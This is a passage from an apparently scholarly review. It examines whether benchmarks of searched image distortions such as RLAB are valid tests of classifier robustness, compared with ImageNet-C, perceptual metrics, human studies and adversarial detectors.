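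The pattern seen in the photograph also held on average across 1,000 images. Halving the brightness gave a mean LPIPS of 0.114, while the single-step gradient-sign attack gave 0.245 when it changed each value by 0.05, or about 13 levels on the 0–255 scale. By this measure, the attack's faint grain alters a picture about twice as much as an obvious darkening.

How serious this failure is depends on what LPIPS is used for. A darkened photograph still shows the same scene, so a low value is reasonable as a measure of similar content, but not as an estimate of whether people would see a difference. Scores from different versions of LPIPS also aren't on the same scale. Asghar and colleagues treat anything over 0.3 as a significant visible difference, while workers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues missed most changes made with a limit of 0.5 on that study's version.

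SSIM and LPIPS both need the original picture for comparison. NIMA, a network trained on people's ratings of photographs, scores an image on its own, and Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues used it to judge pictures from *ColorFool* and competing attacks. On ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-50 as the victim, unaltered photographs scored 5.23 and *ColorFool* 5.24. DeepFool, which is designed to make the smallest possible change in L2 norm, scored 4.93, although the authors call its changes unnoticeable.

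They take the scores as evidence that *ColorFool* does not reduce perceived image quality. But a version of *ColorFool* without protected regions, whose colours they describe as unrealistic, also scored 5.24. On CIFAR-10, pictures altered with Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shifts scored 5.01, higher than the 4.91 of the untouched originals. NIMA evidently responds to something like attractiveness, which strong colours can increase while making a picture less believable.

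### People and networks under visible noise

When noise is strong enough for everyone to see, the interesting comparison is between people's labels and networks' labels. Sharif and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind, in which people named 89% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly in the L2 group and 79% in the L-infinity group. The test is one-sided because the perturbations in those groups were all chosen to make the network fail, not people.

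Testing with random distortions is fairer to the network. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance Under Visual Distortions* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) compared people with networks on pictures with Gaussian noise or blur. The networks did as well as people or better on good pictures but much worse than people on distorted ones. *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of distortion, and people were more robust to nearly all of them. Networks trained on a particular distortion outperformed people on that one, but the training did not help with other distortions. For instance, training on random black and white pixels did not help with another kind of noise that looks similar to people.

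These results are for older networks. In *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues compared newer models with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers. The best models, some trained on far more pictures, beat people on most of the distorted test sets. The people saw each picture only briefly and might have done better with more time. People and models still tended to make mistakes on different pictures.

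When strong noise makes a network misclassify an image, people may not recognise the image either. A benchmark developer therefore has to check that people still give the original label at the noise strength the benchmark uses.

### The missing study of RLAB

The RLAB papers of 2023, 2024 and 2025 support their claims about appearance with norms and example pictures, and none reports a study with viewers. In the 2025 paper, Sarkar and colleagues measure performance by the Lp norm, the number of queries and the success rate. They call the four distortions naturally occurring, but this describes the formulas, not the finished pictures.

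One version of the program, which can mix distortions within a picture, depends even more on the norm. The agent chooses a filter at each step, and Sarkar and colleagues set the filters' strengths so that each adds the same amount to the norm. The agent therefore incurs the same penalty for noise as for a change of brightness. The evidence from SSIM and LPIPS suggests that people would not see the two as equal, and a penalty based on viewers' answers could lead the agent to choose differently.

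A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers would run RLAB, *Square Attack* and a low-norm attack such as SimBA-DCT on the same few hundred photographs, against the same classifier. They would keep only the photographs on which every attack succeeds, or adjust the attacks until their success rates match. Otherwise an attack could look better just because it failed on the difficult photographs. The selection should include many skies, walls and faces, because fur and leaves would hide almost any small change.

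The study also needs two controls for each RLAB picture: one with Gaussian noise of the same L2 norm spread over the whole photograph, and one with the same number of equally strong noisy patches in random places. Few of these controls would fool the classifier, but they don't need to. If viewers accept the even noise but reject RLAB's version, they are objecting to the patches rather than the noise itself. If they also accept the randomly placed patches, they are objecting to where RLAB's search puts the patches, for instance on the smooth parts of an object.

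Viewers should see the perturbations at their true strength, unlike the exaggerated examples in the 2023 comparison. In the realism task, each viewer would see only one version of each photograph, since a clean version would reveal the altered one, and say whether it could have come straight from a camera. The set should include some real photographs with sensor noise, because people who reject all grain would otherwise seem to be detecting attacks. Other groups would do a same-or-different task, with some identical pairs, and a naming task.

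The researchers would need about 900 independent answers for each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a noticing rate of 8% from one of 12%. Sharif's participants each judged 25 pictures in about six minutes for a dollar, so 36 people could provide that many answers. Answers from one person are not fully independent, so a careful study would recruit several times as many people, but it would still be smaller than Bhattad and colleagues' study.

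The claim of realism would be supported if viewers accepted RLAB's images as photographs more often than images from the norm-bounded attacks, and about as often as images with evenly spread noise of the same norm. Each distortion and patch size needs its own test, because success with noise in 2 × 2 patches would give no evidence about dead pixels or the 8 × 8 patches of the 2024 benchmark.

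## Whether simple distortions make a more valid benchmark

A benchmark can be valid for one set of conditions and useless for another, so calling it "more valid" makes little sense without naming the cameras or the attacker it is meant to represent.

Let Q be the distribution of pictures that a classifier f will meet in use, including the noisy and blurred ones. Its error rate there is

R(f) = P( f(x) ≠ y ), for x drawn from Q.

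A test set of random distortions estimates R(f) well if its distortions resemble those in Q and occur about as often. A search measures a different quantity. If T(x; θ) is the distorted picture and Θ contains all the settings the search may use, that quantity is

W(f) = P( f(T(x; θ)) ≠ y for at least one θ in Θ ).

R and W can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose classifier A fails on every photograph at 1% of the distortion settings, while classifier B fails at every setting on 5% of the photographs and never on the rest. Under random distortions, A has an error rate of 1% and B has one of 5%. A thorough search raises A's error rate to 100% but leaves B's at 5%. A is therefore the better choice for sorting holiday photographs, but B is better for someone who expects an opponent to try thousands of settings.

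### How artifacts could spoil a test

Sarkar and colleagues do not explain why a benchmark should avoid unnatural artifacts, but there are good reasons. A pasted texture can make the correct label doubtful. Developers can also train a model to recognise the pattern an attack leaves, which raises the score without making the model better at handling bad photographs. And an error caused by a coloured square may never occur in use.

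There is some evidence that artifacts affect classifiers. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, studied a defence that compresses and reconstructs each picture before classification, in the hope of losing the perturbation on the way. Some compression programs only try to stay close to the original, while others also aim for a realistic result and will invent plausible details, such as the texture of leaves. The researchers attacked the defended classifiers with methods that took the defence into account. The accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in per cent, was:

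| Compression program | Limit of 4 steps, low realism | 4 steps, high realism | 8 steps, low realism | 8 steps, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior (low), HiFiC (high) | 1.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| MRIC | 26.7 | 39.0 | 12.2 | 21.1 |
| CRDR | 16.3 | 34.5 | 8.6 | 21.2 |

With JPEG compression, which has no high-realism version, accuracy was 5.2% at 4 steps and 0.2% at 8. Räber and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of realism. One is that realistic reconstructions lack the artifacts that make a picture unlike the classifier's training data. The other is that the invented details may cover up the perturbation. The results in the table don't distinguish between them. If the first is right, a benchmark full of artifacts partly measures how well classifiers tolerate artifacts. That supports the aim of avoiding artifacts, but the same problem applies equally to the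 borders of RLAB's patches.

The same paper defines the realism of a set of pictures as how closely their distribution matches that of natural pictures. Researchers usually estimate this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a neural network extracts from the two sets and does not need an original for each picture. Sarkar and colleagues could have used it to compare their benchmark with real noisy photographs, but report no such comparison.

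Detectors are programs that try to tell attacked pictures from clean ones, so they show more directly whether an attack leaves a usable cue. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compare two versions of each picture. One is the list of features that a classifier computes. The other is the picture itself after the program has rounded every pixel value up or down to a prime number, with a secret key deciding the direction. The program looks at which known pictures lie nearest in each version and flags the picture if the two neighbourhoods disagree. In tests on CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, where guessing would score 50%, the share of correct decisions was:

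| Attack | Kaul and colleagues | Mahalanobis detector | Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.0 | 86.4 | 67.8 |
| PGD | 97.8 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| Square Attack | 97.6 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| Changed single pixels | 97.0 | 51.7 | 51.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 85.7 | 49.8 | 51.7 |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a picture's features lie from those of each class, and Feature Squeezing checks whether light smoothing changes the classifier's answer. Both work fairly well on *Square Attack* but are no better than guessing on blur. The new detector also does worst on blur, missing 27% of the attacks. Kaul and colleagues explain that blur averages neighbouring pixels, which distorts both versions of the picture in similar ways.

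This modestly supports the idea that simple distortions give detectors fewer cues. But the older detectors also failed to detect single-pixel changes, which people can often see, so a program can't always detect an artifact that is obvious to a viewer. The study did not include RLAB.

The paper also claims that its detector does not flag harmless noise as an attack. It reports an accuracy of 96.43% and a recall of 0.96 on the Gaussian noise of CIFAR-10-C, the only random distortion for which it gives results. Recall can only be calculated if some pictures count as attacks, and the paper does not specify which ones did. The result supports the claim if the test mixed real attacks with harmless noisy pictures. But if the noisy pictures themselves counted as attacks, the detector flagged 96% of them, which contradicts the claim.

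Realistic distortions leave cues too. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, used ImageNet-C pictures from ten classes to study SigLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. They looked for a direction v in the model's internal representation h that marks the presence of a distortion. For shot noise and glass blur, nearly all the methods they tried found a direction that separated distorted pictures from clean ones perfectly or almost perfectly. They then removed that direction,

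h̄ = h − (v·h)v,

and measured how much of the accuracy loss remained. With all but one method, 93% to 110% of the loss from shot noise remained, and 81% to 100% of the loss from glass blur. The remaining method made things worse for both. The information that a picture is noisy was therefore easy to extract, but deleting it did little to restore the correct label. A benchmark of visible distortions can hardly avoid such cues. It is more practical to check whether developers have trained on them.

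### The benchmark of 2024

To make the benchmark, Sarkar and colleagues let RLAB's search continue past the first error until the distortion reached a set level. They made five severities with Gaussian noise and five with Gaussian blur, and used VGG-16, Inception-V3 and ResNet-50 in turn as the victim model. For CIFAR-10 this gives 30 sets of images.

They tried to match the average L2 norm of each severity to that of the corresponding set in CIFAR-10-C, and kept sets within 25% of it. The program skips any photograph that the victim model mislabels without distortion. To keep the comparison fair, they took the same photographs from CIFAR-10-C and from the undistorted test set.

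They then tested ten models for each dataset, from the top of the corruption rankings on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, nearly every model lost at least as much accuracy on the new pictures as on CIFAR-10-C, and some lost more than twice as much. The only exception they name is EDM-WRN-70-16, a network from work on adversarial training, which did slightly better on the new blurred pictures when Inception-V3 was the victim.

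On ImageNet they show results for only one victim, ResNet-50. The text reports larger losses than on ImageNet-C for all ten models, while the caption of the chart claims this only for "most cases". The paper gives the accuracies as bars without numbers, so readers can't easily settle the matter. At severity 5, the mean L2 norms were:

| Distortion | ImageNet-C | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 99.3 | 58.8 |
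| Gaussian blur | 79.8 | 25.6 |

The new pictures caused more errors with a smaller total change. The paper treats this as success, and the caption of the CIFAR-10 chart reads "Lower accuracy means better performance". That is a reasonable way to judge an attack. To judge a benchmark, one would want to know whether the ten models rank differently than on ImageNet-C, and whether the new ranking better predicts performance on real photographs. The paper does not examine either point.

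The printed scoring formula also needs correcting. It adds the error rates at the five severities and subtracts the sum from 1. A model that errs 30% of the time at every severity would then have an accuracy of 1 − 1.5, or −50%. The charts show ordinary accuracies, so they probably use the average error rate instead of the sum.

The freedom to choose the distortions is a better argument for validity. The operator of a camera with failing sensor elements could test a classifier on images with dead pixels, and an auditor could set a level of damage that suits the use. The framework can also search for distortions that produce a particular wrong label, which would help someone mainly worried about false alarms. But the benchmark results cover only noise and blur. Brightness changes, dead pixels and mixtures appear only as example pictures, and the paper has no results for particular wrong labels.

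It is unclear whether anyone outside Hewlett Packard Enterprise has used the benchmark. The paper offers the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet sets to other researchers but gives no download address. In their 2026 tests of random distortions, Akkaya's and Zaigrajew's groups used the older ImageNet-C, and Kaul's used the older CIFAR-10-C.

### What the choice of victim does to the scores

ImageNet-C uses random distortions, whereas the new benchmark uses distortions found by search, which should cause more errors at equal norm. The larger losses therefore confirm that the search also works on other models, but they don't show that ImageNet-C underestimates the errors that ordinary noise causes.

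The transfer results for CIFAR-10 show how much depends on the victim. Each row below contains pictures made to fool one network, and the figures are the accuracy of each network on them, in per cent:

| Victim | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures made for ResNet-50 | 0 | 12.2 | 8.9 |
| Pictures made for Inception-V3 | 20.2 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Pictures made for VGG-16 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 0 |

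The zeros are there by construction, because the program alters a picture until the victim mislabels it. Each network comes last on the pictures made for it, so a benchmark built on a single victim would make that victim look the least robust of the three. The ranking is more consistent when the victims' own results are left out. ResNet-50 then does better than Inception-V3 on the pictures made for VGG-16 and better than VGG-16 on those made for Inception-V3, while Inception-V3 does better than VGG-16 on those made for ResNet-50.

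A network that guesses among ten classes would be right about 10% of the time, so the networks here, with accuracies of 9% to 20%, could extract little useful information from the pictures. Strong random noise might have had much the same effect, so the low accuracies may not be evidence of strong transfer. The published code of CIFAR-10-C uses Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.04 to 0.10, or an L2 norm of about 2 to 5.5, while RLAB needed an average L2 norm of only 1.3 to fool a classifier on pictures of this size. The benchmark pictures therefore carry much more noise than the attack requires. Without a control that places the same noise at random, it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the search.

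On ImageNet, the accuracy of Inception-V3 and VGG-16 on images made for ResNet-50 tended to fall as the noise increased. Random noise would also produce that trend.

The ten ImageNet models are not independent of the victim either. One is the standard ResNet-50, and RobustBench lists seven more as ResNet-50 networks with different training. The other two are DeiT models, which are vision transformers. Perturbations usually transfer better between similar networks, so using ResNet-50 as the victim may have put eight of the ten at a disadvantage. Using three victims on CIFAR-10 guards better against this bias, but each victim produces its own selection of photographs, so their results are not directly comparable.

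That selection also includes only photographs that the victim originally labelled correctly. A model that resembles the victim will therefore start with unusually high accuracy on them, so its accuracy has further to fall. The selection leaves out many difficult photographs that real users would submit. The scores are thus a fair way to compare two distortions of the same photographs, but they do not estimate error rates in real use.

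### Norms, crops and patch borders

The authors rely mainly on the smaller norms to show that the search is efficient. They say they kept the noise levels on ImageNet similar to those of ImageNet-C, as they had on CIFAR-10. At severity 5, however, the new norm is 41% lower for noise and 68% lower for blur, well outside the 25% margin they set for CIFAR-10. The lower norms make the larger losses more impressive, but they also mean that the severities no longer match.

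The norms are also harder to compare than they appear in the table. ImageNet-C consists of central crops, while the new pictures show the whole photograph, so the classifier receives different content from the same photograph even before any distortion. The L2 norm also increases with resolution. Grain with a sigma of 0.15 has an L2 norm of 58 on a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and 78 on one of 299 × 299, the size that Inception-V3 usually takes. The paper does not give the size of the pictures used to calculate its ImageNet norms.

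If the images have 224 × 224 pixels, a norm of 58.8 corresponds to noise with a sigma of 0.15 over the whole image, which is between severities 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C. If half of the image stayed clean, sigma in the other half would be 0.21. Either way, a viewer would see the noise at once, unlike the attack's much smaller perturbations.

Patch borders may also explain the larger losses. A picture with blurred and sharp squares side by side contains edges that an ordinary blurred photograph lacks. These edges may confuse a classifier more than the loss of detail does, which could explain why accuracy falls further at a third of the norm. The benchmark would then be hard because of an artifact and would overstate the harm from an unfocused lens. The same control could test this. If classifiers did equally badly on randomly placed patches, the patches themselves would be the cause.

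The choice of models creates a smaller mismatch. RobustBench ranks models on the fifteen standard distortions of ImageNet-C, so the ten "leading" models were ranked partly on Gaussian noise but not on Gaussian blur. Blur is one of four extra distortions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning models.

### When the correct label is no longer clear

Severe distortion can remove the evidence for the correct label, and a higher benchmark score is then not clearly better. Suppose people can no longer recognise the object in 20% of a benchmark's pictures. A classifier that recognises everything people can will score about 80%. Another that scores 85% must have labelled some of the unrecognisable pictures correctly, perhaps because it detected details that people miss or because it guessed from the background.

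Classifiers do use backgrounds in this way. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe a dataset called *Counteranimal*, which shows animals in usual and unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on ice or on grass. Its developers found that CLIP models, which relate pictures to text, were much less accurate when the surroundings were unusual. Severe distortion may make a polar bear unrecognisable but leave the white ice around it recognisable, and the benchmark would then reward classifiers for relying on the background.

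The new benchmark may have an advantage over ImageNet-C here. Sarkar and colleagues print examples from both at severity 5 and write that their own "retain much more clarity while being more challenging to classify". This is plausible, since their perturbations have lower norms and a patch-based search can leave parts of the object untouched. If it holds generally, more of the errors on their images are real mistakes by the classifier than on ImageNet-C.

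But this is the authors' own impression of a few examples. To test it, researchers would need to ask people to name the objects in both sets, then compare the classifiers on pictures that people name equally well. If the classifiers still did worse on the searched pictures, that would show a weakness that ImageNet-C misses. Zaigrajew and colleagues left another dataset, *MetaShift*, out of their benchmark entirely after they looked through part of it and found pictures that lacked the animal or object named in the label.

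### Whether synthetic distortions predict natural ones

ImageNet-C has critics of its own, and their objections apply to any benchmark that distorts photographs by formula. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. These included formula-based distortions as well as natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs and frames from videos. More accurate models usually do better on everything, so the researchers subtracted this general advantage:

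effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted pictures − the accuracy expected from the ordinary test score.

The expected accuracy came from the trend among standard models. By this measure, robustness to synthetic distortions often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped, but only in some cases.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) tested models on 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken. Methods that helped with the synthetic blur of ImageNet-C also helped with these photographs. Results differed for other natural shifts, and no method helped with all of them.

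The two papers can be reconciled, because ImageNet-C may be a reasonable test of how well a model handles low image quality but a poor test of how well it handles unfamiliar scenes. Synthetic blur is much like the blur in a photograph taken with a shaking hand. Gaussian noise has little in common with a new photograph of a chair from an odd angle, so there is no strong reason to expect a model that resists one to resist the other.

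Another problem is that many robust models owe their scores to training on altered pictures. In *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured how close these alterations come to the test distortions in a network's feature space. They found that models do better on a distortion when their training included a similar alteration. They also made ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten new distortions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Several training methods helped much less on these, which suggests that developers had partly fitted their methods to ImageNet-C.

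This allows a more favourable reading of Sarkar and colleagues' results. Several of the ten models for each dataset were trained on altered pictures, including AugMix and PRIME for CIFAR-10 and AugMix and NoisyMix for ImageNet. That training probably did not cover scattered patches of noise, so the larger losses may reveal the same overfitting. The benchmark would then have some value as a test of unfamiliar distortions, even if no camera produces such pictures. But developers could also obtain unfamiliar distortions without a search or a victim model, as Mintun and colleagues did.

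Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues come closest to the idea behind RLAB in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019, later expanded). They argue that real attackers will use distortions a defender did not train on and will not keep to a small norm limit. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, contains eighteen attacks, including versions of snow and fog with settings optimised against the classifier. The attacks cover many types of distortion, so a defence that works against only one type can't get a high average score. Each attack is also run against the model under test, so no model is at a disadvantage because the test images were made to fool it in particular.

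Because the pictures differ for every model, developers have to run the attacks again each time. A fixed set like that of Sarkar and colleagues is easier to share, but it measures whether pictures made to fool an older model also fool newer ones, and it may become less difficult as models grow less like the old one.

### Equal norm or equal effect

A comparison between kinds of perturbation also depends on what the researchers hold equal. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, criticise ImageNet-C because its severity levels do not mean the same thing for different distortions. They adjusted each perturbation until it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 percentage points, rather than matching norms. They used six simple distortions: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, reduced colour, a large dot hiding part of the picture,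 a wave-like shift and an elastic warp. They also used the repeated gradient-sign attack, and tested everything on five datasets with pictures of birds, cars, animals and other objects.

The researchers then trained networks on each kind of perturbation. Training on attacked pictures lowered accuracy on clean ones in four of the five datasets, while training on simple distortions mostly did not, and on CIFAR-10 raised it. Training on simple distortions also gave a larger gain when they tested each network on the kind of perturbation it had trained on.

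Results on perturbations that a network was not trained on are more relevant to a benchmark. Training on attacked pictures made networks worse at handling the simple distortions, but training on the warp, the wave or the dot also improved performance against the attack. Training on Gaussian noise or blur, the two distortions in the 2024 benchmark, generalised less well than training on these three. The result for noise conflicts with *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, which found that training with well-tuned Gaussian noise helps against many other distortions. The two papers used different datasets and chose their noise levels differently, so neither result refutes the other. Still, a benchmark limited to noise and blur leaves out changes of shape and missing parts, which may matter more.

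A weakness of matching attacks and distortions by their effect on accuracy is that the changes they make to the image differ greatly in size. A gradient-based attack at the usual limits often defeats an ordinary network almost completely, so an attack limited to lowering accuracy by 10 points has to be very faint, while distortions with the same effect are plainly visible. Gulshad and colleagues were therefore comparing training on large, visible changes with training on tiny ones. Their result does not show that a network trained on wavy pictures would withstand an attack of normal strength.

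Whether one benchmark is "harder" than another depends heavily on how the distortions are matched. At equal norm, searched noise is harder than random noise. If the two are matched by effect, they are equally hard by definition. Researchers can then ask whether they cause errors on the same photographs or rank the models differently, and those questions bear more directly on validity.

### Which test answers which question

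Users of a robustness benchmark may want to know how often a classifier will fail on bad photographs, whether some ordinary distortion within given limits could make it fail, or how well it would resist an attacker. These questions need different tests:

| Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often will errors occur in normal use? | Random distortions in realistic proportions, checked against real photographs | May miss rare failures |
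| Can some realistic distortion cause an error? | A thorough search over a few settings for the whole picture, run on the classifier itself | Gives no frequency of errors |
| Will the classifier withstand an attacker? | Several strong attacks adapted to the classifier and its defences | A new attack may still succeed |

ImageNet-C is better suited to measuring average reliability than a benchmark built by search, but it weights its fifteen distortions and five severities equally, and real cameras may not produce them equally often. A company with its own photographs can get a better estimate by measuring the noise and blur in them and reproducing those amounts. The search used by Sarkar and colleagues would bias that estimate because it selects the places where errors are most likely.

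RLAB seems designed for the second question, but distorting patches makes it less suited to answering it. It would be a better fit if it searched over the strength of a blur or the random draw of the noise for the whole picture, much as Engstrom and colleagues did with rotations and shifts. Such a search would probably find fewer errors, but more realistic ones.

Security needs the most demanding test because an attacker can ignore natural distortions. The test must also cover what the attacker knows, as the detector of Kaul and colleagues shows. Against an attack designed to avoid detection, the detector was right 86.7% of the time when the attacker knew nothing of its secret key. Its accuracy fell to 65.3% when the attacker knew three-quarters of the key and to 55.2%, close to guessing, when the attacker knew all of it. Testing on noisy pictures would not have revealed this dependence,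 whether the noise was chosen at random or by search.
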